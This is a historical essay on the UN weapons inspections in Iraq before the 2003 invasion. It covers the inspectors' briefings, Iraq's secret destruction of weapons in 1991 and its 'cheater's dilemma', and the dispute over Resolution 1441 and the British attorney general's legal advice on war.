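Iraq had declared the most serious violation itself. Its declaration of December 2002 described the Al Samoud 2 (spelled Al Samud II in American reports), a missile that had flown 183 kilometres in a test, 33 more than the ceasefire allowed. Iraq had also imported 380 rocket engines in breach of the arms embargo. It had built the missile with a diameter of 760 mm, although UNSCOM had told it in 1994 to keep missile diameters below 600 mm. Iraqi officials insisted that the missile would stay within the range limit, but a panel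 of experts from six countries unanimously disagreed. On 21 February 2003, UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles, and Iraq began on 1 March.

Iraq had destroyed 34 missiles by 7 March, when Blix told the Council, "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks." The two inspectorates put the total at 72 in a joint statement that the IAEA published on 17 March. In June, *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (Blix, 2003) gave a lower figure, 50 of the 75 missiles that Iraq had declared as deployed. Blix may not have been counting missiles the army had yet to receive. Half of the declared warheads and 98 per cent of the engines were still intact when the inspectors left.

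### How the briefings changed

Blix distinguished between Iraq's cooperation on process, such as opening doors and allowing flights, and on substance, which meant handing over prohibited items or showing that they no longer existed. On 27 January he was fairly satisfied with process, but said that Iraq "appears not to have come to a genuine acceptance – not even today" of disarmament. Most of its 12,000-page declaration reprinted earlier documents. One of these was missing a table showing the import of 650 kilograms of material for growing bacteria, and someone had renumbered the pages, so Blix thought the omission was deliberate. Iraq was also refusing to guarantee the safety of U-2 flights.

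By 14 February Iraq had accepted the flights and given UNMOVIC the names of 83 people who it said had helped destroy chemical weapons in 1991. It had also agreed to reduce the number of officials accompanying each inspector from as many as five to about one. Blix saw possible signs of "a more active attitude", although Iraq's latest papers contained no new evidence.

UNMOVIC was more critical in its written report two weeks later. It called the disarmament achieved "very limited so far" and found it hard to understand why Iraq had not taken its recent steps earlier. Blix explained on 7 March that he had finished that report before Iraq began destroying missiles. He now said that Iraqi initiatives had accelerated since the end of January and could be seen as "active" or even "proactive". But he said they were not the "immediate" cooperation that Resolution 1441 demanded, and that their value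 depended on how many questions they settled.

UNMOVIC's requests for private interviews show how far Iraq had moved. The figures come from Blix's briefings, UNMOVIC's February report and Arms Control Today.

| By | People asked | Accepted UNMOVIC's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 11 | 0 |
| 28 February | 28 | 3 |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 |
| 18 March | 54 | 14 |

ElBaradei could say more about the nuclear question. His IAEA briefing of 7 March, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, reported "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme". Iraq had given his team design documents, purchase records and committee minutes for its rocket, and centrifuge experts concluded that the aluminum tubes were probably not for centrifuges. The papers also explained the tight tolerances, which had been the CIA's best evidence. Iraqi engineers had first set them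 by measuring a few imported rockets, and committees had later changed them. ElBaradei added that industry at most Iraqi sites had deteriorated substantially over the past four years. He expected to give the Council a thorough assessment "in the near future".

Both men disputed particular claims, such as those about the tubes and the decontamination trucks, and wanted to continue the inspections. Neither certified that Iraq had disarmed or used these briefings to argue against an invasion. Blix said the main remaining tasks would take months, not weeks or years, even if Iraq cooperated and outside pressure continued, and that monitoring would have to go on after that.

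Blix expressed more doubt in private. On 20 February, according to the Iraq Inquiry, he told Blair that "perhaps there was not much WMD in Iraq after all" and that it would be "paradoxical and absurd" if 250,000 men invaded and found very little.

### Why "unaccounted for" does not mean "exists"

Inspectors called a weapon unaccounted for if they had reason to think Iraq had once possessed it but lacked good evidence of what had become of it. They reached the quantity by subtraction:

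unaccounted for = made or imported − shown to be used, destroyed or surrendered

The result may be large because a state has kept weapons, or because it overstated its production, used weapons without recording it, or destroyed them without witnesses.

Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, during its war with Iran. An Iraqi air force document recorded only 13,000. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, twice the American upper estimate for Iraq's whole stockpile. But the two figures came from Iraqi documents, either of which could have been wrong, and inspectors had not found the bombs. "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," Blix told the Council, though he did not rule it out.

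Even a successful check could leave questions unanswered. Iraq said that in 1991 it had destroyed 157 aerial bombs built for biological agents. Arms Control Today reports that excavations by UNSCOM and UNMOVIC accounted for 128 of them, and that the liquid in two of the bombs tested positive for anthrax. This supported Iraq's account, but 29 bombs were still missing, and inspectors could not tell from the remains how much agent Iraq had originally made.

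The UN resolutions required Iraq to explain gaps in the accounting for its weapons, so it failed to comply whenever it left one unexplained. That failure was weak evidence of hidden weapons, because a state that had secretly destroyed its weapons would leave gaps too.

British ministers were more alarmed by the gaps. On 7 March UNMOVIC offered Council members a working document that grouped the open questions into "clusters" and listed what Iraq could do to resolve each. It contained much less about the years after 1998 than about the years before. Straw told Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, that reading it "made his hair stand on end". Blair told the Commons on 18 March that it listed 29 areas in which inspectors had been unable to get information. He argued that the Council should have condemned Iraq because of these questions and its other failures, and used force if Iraq still did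 not cooperate.

### The argument over more time

Governments had good reason to distrust Iraq. It had hidden its biological programme from UNSCOM for four years, and Blair called it "palpably absurd" to believe that Saddam had since decided to destroy his weapons. Sceptics also had some reason to doubt the inspections. Blix pointed out that Iraq itself had declared almost all the weapons that were destroyed before 1998. UNSCOM had supervised destruction and reconstructed past programmes well, but had rarely found hidden weapons.

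That record would look much the same if Iraq had few weapons left to find. Inspectors could also be useful without finding every shell. UNMOVIC was making six or seven surprise visits a day, which would have made it risky to build or run a production plant. Blix thought an effective inspection presence would deter Iraq from restarting its programmes.

According to the United Nations summary of the Council's debate on 7 March, supporters of military action also argued that Iraq was cooperating only because an army was waiting on its border. Blix thought strong outside pressure might well explain the inspectors' easy access, and ElBaradei gave a similar explanation for Iraq's recent help. But if the threat of force was producing results, that was a reason to maintain it, and a reason to invade only if the threat could not last.

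Straw told Annan that the military build-up "could not be maintained for ever". American commanders feared that delay would give Iraq time to prepare and cost more lives, and Blair later wrote that his own military was worried too. The best practical argument against waiting was that Saddam might have held out until the troops went home and then refused further inspections, as he had after 1998.

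The length of time the troops would have had to stay was negotiable. UNMOVIC had planned a 120-day work programme, and on 14 March President Jacques Chirac of France told Blair he would consider a shorter period. Britain had just proposed six tests for Iraq to meet within ten days, but Bush was very reluctant to accept any delay. A few more months of deployment would have been expensive, but much less so than the occupation that followed, which kept British forces in Iraq for six years. Ministers did not foresee that cost because Britain planned to cut its forces substantially within four months of the invasion.

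The hardest objection to answer was that no amount of time would let inspectors prove that Iraq had no weapons. Blix admitted that the inspectors did not know "every cave and corner", and ElBaradei warned that any verification would leave some uncertainty. Blair therefore proposed to judge Saddam's attitude. He told Bush that the proposed deadline of 17 March was too soon for Iraq to disarm but allowed enough time to see whether Saddam had had a change of heart, and that if he had, the inspectors could have as much time as they liked. But the evidence on his attitude was also mixed, because Iraq had started late but was doing more each week.

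The inspectors had never promised to prove that Iraq had no hidden weapons. Further searches could lower the probability that it did, and inspectors could then monitor for new ones. A search that finds nothing is more reassuring if such a search would rarely miss weapons that were there. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government is 90 per cent sure a state has hidden weapons, and that inspectors then search for nine months and find nothing.

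| Chance that three months of searching miss real weapons | Belief after 3 months | After 6 months | After 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 88% | 85% | 82% |
| 50% | 82% | 69% | 53% |
| 20% | 64% | 26% | 7% |

If inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of missing weapons that exist, each empty search halves the odds that Iraq has them. Three empty searches would lower the odds from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, then 2.25 to 1, then 1.125 to 1. This calculation is generous to the inspectors because it treats the searches as independent, whereas well-hidden weapons may escape all of them.

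An enrichment programme needs large plants and thousands of machines, so inspectors are less likely to miss one than a small store of anthrax. More time would therefore have helped most with the nuclear question, where ElBaradei was already close to an answer. Months of further work on biological weapons might not have settled the Council's disagreement.

### Why the agencies did not reassess

The first row of the table covers a government that believes its opponent can hide anything, so no number of empty searches will change its mind. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee was close to that position. The Iraq Inquiry found that the committee attributed the lack of evidence to Iraq's ability to conceal its activities and deceive inspectors. In December 2002 the committee made the judgments in the September dossier part of the test for Iraq, so an honest declaration would have failed.

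After 9 September nobody asked the committee to review whether the weapons existed, and it did not suggest a review itself. From October it focused on how Iraq was treating the inspectors and how Saddam might respond to an attack. It never considered whether the prospect of an invasion had changed his position. The inquiry thought that Blix's February briefing might have prompted a review and that his briefing of 7 March certainly should have.

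A review beginning on 7 March would have had less than two weeks before the invasion, and Blix still thought Iraq might have hidden weapons. But the committee did not need to establish that Iraq was disarmed to tell ministers that the inspections had made its September judgments less certain.

Blair had also made the search results less important politically. On 24 January he suggested to Bush that even without a "smoking gun", Blix could report a pattern of non-cooperation, and that this would be enough to win support for military action. Two days later he told a television interviewer that the inspectors did not have to find WMD. His position was a reasonable reading of a resolution that demanded active cooperation, but it meant that a failure to find weapons would barely weaken the case for war, even though finding them would strengthen it.

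The American agencies were no quicker to reconsider the tubes or Curveball's mobile plants, although UN inspectors had found evidence against both claims.

### Whether war was a last resort

By early March the inspectors' results were unlikely to change the American timetable. The British embassy in Washington reported that only political trouble for Britain was likely to affect the schedule significantly. Blair told the president of Chile on 6 March that the United States would go ahead without the UN if asked to wait until April or May.

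The Iraq Inquiry concluded that the diplomatic options "had not at that stage been exhausted" and that military action was "therefore not a last resort". When Britain abandoned the second resolution on 17 March, the discussion in the Security Council suggested that only the United States, Britain and Spain believed no alternative to force remained. Blair blamed France for the impasse. But Chirac had said a week earlier that war would become "inevitable" if the inspectors reported that they could not guarantee Iraq's disarmament, and that it was not inevitable yet.

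The inquiry's conclusion would hold even if Iraq had turned out to have weapons, because it concerns what governments could still have tried in March 2003. The conclusion leaves open whether force might have become necessary later. Blair wrote in his memoir that he had "little doubt" the allies would have had to deal with Saddam at some point.

On 17 March the IAEA announced that the American government had advised ElBaradei late the night before to withdraw his staff from Baghdad. UNMOVIC completed its work programme that week and set out 12 key tasks for Iraq. According to the Arms Control Association, it reported that inspections had detected no prohibited activities dating from 1998 to 2002. The Security Council met to discuss the programme on 19 March, and the air strikes began that night.

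## Why Iraq could not prove it had disarmed

Many of the questions still on UNMOVIC's list in March 2003 were about a few weeks in 1991, when Iraq destroyed weapons in secret and kept no adequate record. Iraqi officials spent much of the next twelve years trying to account for weapons they no longer had. Historians can now follow some of their reasoning, because Saddam recorded his meetings and American forces captured many of the tapes.

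### The secret destruction of 1991

In spring 1991 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, met the weapons scientists to decide what to tell the UN. *Cheaters Dilemma*, a 2023 seminar by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer based partly on Iraqi officials' private papers, describes the discussion. The scientists advised telling the truth, since Iraq could hardly hide programmes with thousands of employees. Kamel chose to declare only what he thought foreign governments already knew.

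After the June confrontation over the vehicles carrying calutrons, Blix, then head of the IAEA, flew to Baghdad and suggested that Iraq might simply have misread the resolution and could now correct its declaration. Officials told him there was nothing to correct, but days later Iraq admitted its enrichment work.

Iraq was still hiding thousands of chemical weapons and some biological ones. Declaring them would expose its first declaration as a lie, but inspectors might find them if Iraq kept them, so Saddam had them destroyed in secret. Steve Coll, a journalist who sued the Pentagon for captured records, described the operation in an interview, *Steve Coll on Saddam Hussein and the Limits of American Power* (Marquis, Coll and Patja, 2024). Trucks drove into the desert at night, crews poured chemicals into the sand, and nobody took photographs or kept inventories.

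Several Iraqi officials later said independently that they had feared an attack if they admitted to more weapons. Coll adds that Saddam did not want foreigners to dismantle his arsenal on television. He also expected that once inspectors found nothing, France and Russia would help him escape the sanctions.

Iraq destroyed much of the proof along with the weapons. Some of the remaining papers were incriminating, because a record of destroying a weapon also showed that Iraq had possessed it. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study of Iraq's response to foreign pressure, gives an example from a CIA review: Iraq hid documents on the destruction of its missile propellant because they would have shown that it had made its own oxidiser before 1991.

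Iraq's security services had carried out much of the weapons destruction, and the government refused to discuss those services with inspectors. Iraq had also tested biological weapons on political prisoners. According to Braut-Hegghammer, senior officials often mentioned the Nuremberg trials when they discussed among themselves what disclosure might lead to.

### Kamel's defection

By early 1995 the inspectors had firm evidence of a biological programme. Tariq Aziz, Saddam's chief diplomat, wanted to admit it. Kamel objected that Iraq had hidden the biological work inside its chemical declarations, so an admission would reopen every file. Iraq's partial admission that July was a compromise between them.

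Kamel fled to Jordan the next month. On 22 August he met Rolf Ekéus, the head of UNSCOM, and two other officials in Amman for about three hours. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* quotes him as saying "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." He said he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. He also said Iraq had kept blueprints and moulds for missiles and had hidden two launchers, as a first step towards resuming production.

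Kamel knew the programmes well and no longer had any reason to protect Saddam, but he was not a perfect witness. He denied the crash programme of 1990, although Iraq had admitted it and other accounts say he ordered it. His statement about the weapons was largely right, but when he left, Iraq was hiding both its past work and a biological programme it had not yet abandoned.

In making the case for war, Bush and Powell both cited Kamel as evidence of how much Iraq had concealed, but neither mentioned that he had said the weapons were gone. According to Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed*, a *Newsweek* reporter obtained the interview transcript, which became public shortly before the invasion.

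Officials in Baghdad were not sure what Kamel would reveal. A week after he fled, they drew up a list of the programmes he knew about. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the centrifuge programme, recalled that they then boxed up the hidden documents and locked them in a henhouse on Kamel's farm for the inspectors to find. The documents were real, but Iraq falsely claimed that Kamel had hidden them.

CIA reviewers concluded after the war that the disclosure had been "a genuine attempt to come clean" while saving face, and that major concealment had ended in 1995. At the time, though, the papers persuaded Western analysts that Iraq was very good at deception, because they showed more work on biological bombs and warheads than the UN had suspected. *Husain Kamil's Defection Dampens Hopes Of Lifting Of Sanctions* (1995), an article in the oil-industry newsletter MEES, reported within two weeks that the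 prospects for ending the oil embargo had dimmed.

### The cheater's dilemma

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, gives Iraq's predicament its name. New admissions made it less likely that the Security Council would lift the sanctions, but continued denial kept the sanctions in place too. The process went roughly as follows:

1. Iraq made a false declaration and hid or destroyed whatever contradicted it.
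2. Inspectors found evidence that the declaration was false.
3. Iraq admitted what they had found and as little else as possible.
4. The admission proved that Iraq had lied, so inspectors reopened related questions and sceptical governments had a new reason to keep the sanctions.
5. Iraqi officials saw that they had gained nothing and became more reluctant to volunteer the next item, which inspectors then found for themselves.

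*Harrer on Iraqi WMD* quotes Jafar, the former head of enrichment, describing the result: "One cover-up led to another, and another."

A government in this position would disclose something voluntarily only if

(chance of relief after disclosing − chance of relief after denying) × value of relief > cost of what the disclosure reveals

Suppose, with invented figures, that relief is worth 100 units to the government. If disclosure raises the chance of relief from 10 to 40 per cent, the government gains 30 units on average by disclosing, so it should reveal any secret it values at less than that. If the chance is 10 per cent whether or not it discloses, it gains nothing and should keep even a trivial secret. Its silence would then be weak evidence of whether it still has weapons.

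In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was resisting inspection mainly to preserve its options for the future, and less from fear of exposing its past. Braut-Hegghammer thinks this judgment was sensible at the time, and Obeidi's recollection that Saddam ordered the centrifuge work to resume right after the war supports her view. She criticizes the agencies for never seriously revisiting the judgment as Iraq's cooperation increased. In 1992 UN inspectors were already telling Washington and London in private that Iraq's weapons no longer threatened the region and that the remaining work was accounting.

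The dilemma worsened in 2002, when a new admission might lead to an invasion. Early that year Iraqi officials considered publishing their old weapons declarations in newspapers to answer the accusations. They decided against it because publication would spread weapons designs in breach of Iraq's treaty obligations, embarrass former suppliers and reveal details of its missiles. In the papers Braut-Hegghammer read, nobody objected that publication would expose an active programme.

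Iraqi officials compiling the December 2002 declaration removed some historical facts that Iraq had already given the UN, because they feared that someone would treat them as new violations. The missing table of bacterial growth material that Blix complained about may have been one of these cuts, in which case the officials' attempt to avoid new accusations made Iraq look guilty.

### Officials who disobeyed or were afraid

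Saddam also depended on subordinates who had their own interests and whom he could not fully supervise, which economists call a principal-agent problem. Braut-Hegghammer found that the official in charge of dealing with the inspectors spent hours in early 2003 pleading with his staff to cooperate, but some did not. Individuals hid centrifuge designs and other documents, sometimes in their own gardens, hoping to profit from them or waiting for the regime to fall.

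Fear gave other officials a reason to hide things. Marquis (2024) writes in *When Aiming for Your Adversary's Achilles Heel May Lead to Shooting Yourself*, a review of Coll's book *The Achilles Trap* (2024), that when inspectors found a stray file on weapons, the authorities investigated who was to blame. A scientist who came across an old document might therefore think it safer to hide it than to hand it over, regardless of the latest order.

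Saddam and his ministers repeatedly asked whether Iraq had any active WMD programmes. Braut-Hegghammer takes these questions as a sign that they could not keep track of their own scientists. Some of those scientists had proposed new biological work and had been told that it would violate UN resolutions. A suspicious analyst could have read the leaders' questions as a sign of interest in such programmes. Some of Saddam's senior officials did not believe him when he said Iraq had no WMD.

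Iraq's compliance could look like concealment, as in an intercepted conversation that Powell played during his speech. In it, one Republican Guard commander told another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they appeared. According to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, a Pentagon study of captured records concluded that Powell and the agencies had misunderstood the conversation. Braut-Hegghammer found a similar instruction telling officials not to mention nerve gas in any communication. Iraq had no nerve gas, and the government did not want inspectors to find a careless phrase and call it a violation. A state that was hiding nerve gas would have given the same order, so the intercept was weak evidence either way.

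*Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts most of this account but objects that it blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. The objection is strongest for 1995, when the inspectors did receive the documents from the farm and Iraq's position still got worse.

### Iran and the CIA

A more familiar explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. According to RFE/RL, Duelfer told the Senate in 2004 that Saddam had been deliberately ambiguous, mainly to deter Iran, and that many senior officers were unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq had such weapons. UN inspectors had suggested the same motive in 1992. The Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD* reports that the Pentagon's study also found that Saddam feared looking weak to Iran, but decided in late 2002 that he had to convince the West he was disarmed. An update to the article quotes an FBI report in which Saddam, after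 his capture, said that a disarmed Iraq would have been "extremely vulnerable" to Iran.

Fear of Iran probably explains some of what Iraq did in 1991. When an inspector asked Kamel why Iraq had at first kept some missiles and chemical weapons, he answered, "Our main worry was Iran." But *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new evidence in the captured records that Saddam kept up a bluff after that. Iraq publicly denied having weapons, and Saddam denied it in private too. At a meeting in 1998 he worried that his own colleagues might suspect otherwise and told them, "We have nothing; not even one screw." Iraq had destroyed the weapons in secret, which alone could explain why the officers were uncertain.

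A bluff aimed at Iran also cannot explain why Iraq handed over its files in 1995 or why officials cut harmless old facts from the 2002 declaration, but the cheater's dilemma explains both.

Coll emphasises a different mistake. Saddam assumed the CIA already knew he had no weapons, so he took the accusations as a pretext for removing him and saw little point in disproving them. He could have believed this and still tried to hide old secrets from the CIA, if he thought the agency knew what Iraq had now but not everything it had done before. Coll warns that Saddam was nearly always performing, even for his cabinet, so no single recording is enough to establish what he thought.

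The CIA made the opposite mistake. In a January 2006 review, which the National Security Archive (2012) got released, it faulted its analysts for failing to look at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism".

### What Washington could have promised

Iraq had a reason to tell the truth only if doing so could end the sanctions, and the governments that maintained them gave it little cause to think it would. In August 1991 Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given up everything and had not received even "a piece of bread" in return. In November 1993, after two years of refusing, Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, hoping the Security Council would lift the sanctions at once, but the Council kept them in place.

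Iraq could no longer prove the complete disarmament that Washington and London demanded, and the United States also wanted Saddam removed. Three successive presidents, beginning with George H. W. Bush in May 1991, authorised covert action to remove him. In October 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made his overthrow official policy. Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Ekéus later said that his own strategy had depended on a credible prospect of ending the sanctions, which American leaders could not offer for political reasons.

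In the early 1990s they could have offered a schedule that eased sanctions each time inspectors closed a file and restored them automatically if Iraq cheated. They could also have promised not to prolong the sanctions because of anything Iraq voluntarily admitted about its past. Long-term monitoring would have given some protection against rearmament. But Washington would have had to accept that Saddam might stay in power, and it had good reasons to be wary. In 1994 he moved troops towards Kuwait to try to force an end to the sanctions, and he still hoped to rebuild his weapons once they were lifted.

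The United States did not even have a secret channel to Saddam between 1991 and the invasion, Coll told Marquis and colleagues. President Bill Clinton told Blair that he would have telephoned Saddam, but Congress would have "roasted" him for it. The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* notes that Washington rebuffed the offers Saddam sent through diplomats and journalists, and that nobody can know whether he was serious.

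By 2002 Iraq needed the United States to make a different promise, that it would not invade if the inspectors reported enough progress. In April of that year, Bush said publicly that he had decided Saddam had to go. In his final ultimatum in March 2003, he demanded that Saddam leave the country, and he said privately that American troops would go in even if Saddam left. A Security Council resolution could have made a promise not to invade harder to break, but it could not have convinced Saddam while regime change remained American policy.

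The lack of a credible promise does not explain why Iraq readmitted the inspectors in 2002 and cooperated more as the invasion approached, and *Sanctions with Inspectors* concedes that this behavior does not fit its theory. Iraqi officials may have hoped only to weaken the case for war. At a dinner in Baghdad in February 2003, one of them told Blix that war was coming and "nothing you or we can do will stop it".

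### What Iraq could still prove in 2002

| Kind of proof | Condition in 2002 and 2003 |
|---|---|
| Weapons and agents destroyed in 1991 | Mostly gone; excavation could confirm some bombs, but not the original quantity of agent |
| Inventories and photographs of the destruction | Never made, or destroyed |
| The 1991 orders on what to destroy and what to keep | Requested by UNSCOM in 1998 and not supplied |
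| People who took part | Many still available, but afraid to talk |
| Factories, laboratories and equipment | Open to inspection and monitoring |
| Recent designs and purchase records | Available, including those for the aluminum tubes |

The orders might have helped most in settling questions about the past. Richard Butler, Ekéus's successor at UNSCOM, asked Aziz in August 1998 for the orders and the reports on how officials had carried them out, according to the transcript *Aziz-Butler 3 August Talks*. The orders could have shown what Saddam meant to keep, though probably not whether everyone had obeyed him.

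Iraq could show what it was doing in the present much more easily than what it had done in the past. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the IAEA had concluded by 1999 that Iraq had no practical ability left to make nuclear material for weapons, even though the agency could not verify every claim of destruction. New inspections could test whether that was still true without a complete account of what happened in 1991.

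In the last weeks before the war, Amir al-Saadi, Saddam's chief scientific adviser, proposed several ways to settle the remaining questions about the past. Braut-Hegghammer reports that Blix thought these proposals were feasible within months, perhaps weeks. She believes they could have resolved the questions in substance, if not completely. Iraqi officials also investigated the claims about tubes, magnets and uranium, gave the IAEA their answers, and were frustrated that the agency took weeks to report the results to the Council.

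## Who had the authority to declare a breach

The inspectors who received Iraq's answers reported to the Security Council. Several Council members assumed that the Council would decide whether Iraq had broken the ceasefire terms badly enough to justify a war, but the resolution they adopted on 8 November 2002 did not clearly reserve that decision for the Council. In March 2003 the American and British governments, which were making the accusation, decided for themselves that Iraq had failed to comply.

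### Resolution 1441, paragraph by paragraph

The United States and Britain sponsored Resolution 1441, and the Council adopted it unanimously after weeks of bargaining. France and Russia had worried that the first draft set too low a threshold for military action, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441*. The table is based on the final text, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441* (2002).

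| Paragraph | What the Council decided | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations | Whether this was enough to end the ceasefire |
| 2 | Iraq gets "a final opportunity to comply", under tougher inspections | How long the opportunity would last |
| 4 | False statements or omissions in Iraq's declaration, and any failure to cooperate fully, will be a further material breach, to go to the Council "for assessment" | Whether minor failures count, who reports them, and what the Council has to assess |
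| 11 | Blix and ElBaradei must immediately report any interference or failure to disarm | Whether their regular briefings count as such reports |
| 12 | The Council will meet at once on receiving a report, "to consider the situation" | What happens if the Council meets and cannot agree |
| 13 | The Council recalls its repeated warnings of "serious consequences" | What the consequences are, and who may impose them |

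A material breach is a violation serious enough to release other parties from their commitments, in this case the ceasefire. The American Society of International Law's note *Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply* points out that diplomats widely understood "serious consequences" to include armed force. But the resolution lacked a clear trigger, meaning the finding or event that permits a forcible response. An agreement on AI training would also need a clear trigger.

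The drafters deliberately left open whether a second resolution was needed. Four days after the vote, Straw said privately that France and Russia had agreed to this.

Governments publicly gave different accounts of what they had just voted for. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) summarises their statements. The American ambassador said the text contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity", meaning that a breach would not automatically lead to war. He added that if the Council failed to act, nothing in the resolution would stop a member state from enforcing UN resolutions itself. Britain's ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, promised that any further breach would return to the Council for discussion. Mexico said that force required the Council's prior, explicit authorisation. Syria said it had voted in favour only after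 assurances that nobody would use the resolution as a pretext to attack Iraq.

### The revival argument

Peter Goldsmith, the attorney general and so the British government's chief legal adviser, examined the legal grounds for war in a secret opinion for Blair dated 7 March 2003. *The Guardian* published it two years later as *Full text* (Goldsmith, 2005). He rejected self-defence because it requires an actual or imminent attack, and said international law did not recognise the broader right to pre-empt future dangers that Washington was claiming. He also saw no case for humanitarian intervention. That left authorisation by the Security Council, which Britain hoped to find in a resolution twelve years old:

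1. In November 1990 the Council adopted Resolution 678, which authorised states to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the area.
2. The ceasefire terms of 1991, in Resolution 687, suspended this authority but did not cancel it.
3. A sufficiently serious breach of those terms destroys the basis of the ceasefire.
4. The 1990 authority then revives, and states may use force without a new authorisation.

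Britain and the United States had used this argument to justify air strikes in January 1993 and December 1998, and the UN's legal counsel had supported it in 1992. Goldsmith accepted it too, but he warned Blair that few academic lawyers did.

The two governments disagreed about the third step. Britain had always held that only the Council could decide whether a breach was serious enough, since the Council had set the terms. The United States held that a breach was a matter of objective fact, which any state could assess for itself. Goldsmith knew of no other country that shared the American view. Whether Iraq had anthrax was a matter of fact, but a government could be sure of the answer and still be wrong. Inspections can't settle how grave a violation must be to end a ceasefire, because that is a judgment.

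Under the British view, then, the legality of war without a second resolution depended on whether the Council had already decided the matter in Resolution 1441. The attorney general's advice of 7 March sets out both readings of paragraph 12. The paragraph's use of the verb "consider" supported the reading that no second resolution was needed. France and Russia had proposed wording that would have required the Council to *decide* what to do, but it was not adopted. American officials insisted they had said throughout that they would never accept such a requirement.

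On the opposing reading, the Council could hardly "assess" a breach under paragraph 4 without deciding something. If it decided nothing, the meeting would be a formality, and states could go to war "even if an overwhelming majority of the Council were opposed". Goldsmith also had little evidence of what the French had meant by their vote, beyond American assurances and a couple of telegrams. France might have accepted the word "consider" because it thought this would let it insist on a second resolution later.

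### From "reasonable case" to "better view"

The Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action* records that on 11 November 2002 Goldsmith told Blair's chief of staff he was "not at all optimistic" about the legal position without a second resolution. Blair's office put off asking for formal advice. In mid-January Goldsmith gave Blair a draft saying that a further resolution was necessary. He then discussed the negotiations with Greenstock and with American officials in Washington, and on 27 February he told Blair's staff that there was a "reasonable case" that no further resolution was needed.

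He repeated this on 7 March, with heavy qualifications. He defined a reasonable case as one that a lawyer could argue in court with a reasonable prospect of success, the standard Britain had used for the Kosovo war in 1999. He still considered a second resolution the safest course, and said a court "might well conclude" that Britain needed one. The argument would also work only with "hard evidence" that Iraq had not complied, and the inspectors' views on that would be "highly significant". Blix and ElBaradei briefed the Council the same day, and Blix described faster cooperation from Iraq.

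This was not enough for the people who would have to carry out the policy. After a meeting on 11 March, Admiral Michael Boyce, the head of the armed forces, and Juliet Wheldon, a senior government lawyer speaking for the civil service, asked for a plain answer on whether the war would be lawful. Goldsmith understood them to be worried that soldiers and officials could be personally liable. On 13 March he told his staff that the "better view" was that Britain could use force without another resolution.

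Lord Goldsmith had no new legal argument. He told the inquiry that he had answered a different question and had been too cautious on 7 March, and he denied that anyone had put pressure on him. His answer six days later did not resolve the doubts he had listed on 7 March about the French vote and the role of the Council, although it is possible to think an argument reasonable and then, on reflection, to think it right.

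#### The letter to the prime minister

Goldsmith still held that only the Council could find a material breach. He now concluded that it had done so in advance, in paragraph 4, by deciding that *any* failure to cooperate fully would be a material breach. On his reading, someone still had to establish that Iraq had failed to cooperate fully, but the Council did not have to judge how serious the failures were.

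On 14 March his office wrote to Blair's, asking it to confirm that Blair believed Iraq had committed further material breaches, "as this is a judgment for the Prime Minister". Blair's office replied the next day that this was his "unequivocal view", and gave the wording of paragraph 4 itself as the reasons. Neither letter mentioned the inspectors' views. On 6 March Blair had told his cabinet that it was for the Security Council to determine whether Saddam was cooperating fully.

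Goldsmith told the Iraq Inquiry that he had wanted Blair to think about the question "consciously and deliberately", and that a lawyer depends on his client for the facts. When the inquiry asked whether Blair could decide that Iraq was in further material breach, Goldsmith answered "No". Blair had only to decide that Iraq had failed to cooperate, because the Council had already settled what such a failure meant in law. Goldsmith's position is consistent, although it is not quite what the letter asked. It also made the factual finding the last check before war, and left it to Blair, who had been arguing for months that Iraq was guilty.

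Blair did have evidence that Iraq was not cooperating fully, particularly on interviews. He told the inquiry that he had gone back over Blix's reports, which showed this. If any shortfall counted as a material breach, he was right that Iraq was in breach. In November, however, Straw had assured Parliament that a material breach meant "something significant". After the war he told the inquiry that Iraq's obligation "was not to comply a bit". The government therefore judged Iraq by a lower threshold than the one it had described to Parliament. It never commissioned advice on whether the evidence was strong enough, and the inquiry could not establish exactly what Blair had relied on.

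On 17 March Goldsmith published his conclusion in a short written answer to Parliament. He wrote that it was "plain" that Iraq had failed to comply, and that the 1990 authority to use force had therefore revived. The cabinet received this answer but not his advice of 7 March, which gave arguments on both sides. Ministers hardly questioned him. The inquiry found that they had not been misled but should have known about the legal uncertainty before they endorsed a war. On 18 March the House of Commons voted on a motion that cited Goldsmith's opinion. Bindman's *Tony Blair and the Iraq war* recounts that Elizabeth Wilmshurst, the Foreign Office's deputy legal adviser, resigned over the decision to go to war.

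### The resolution nobody voted on

While Goldsmith was considering whether Britain needed a second resolution, British diplomats were still trying to get one. The 7 March draft would have had the Council decide that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity unless the Council concluded by 17 March that Iraq was cooperating fully and handing over its weapons.

The word "unless" reversed the usual burden. If the members disagreed or did nothing, Iraq would have been in breach. Clearing it would have required a new decision, which the United States or Britain could have vetoed. The Council would have given the accusers control of the verdict, though at least knowingly and by a vote.

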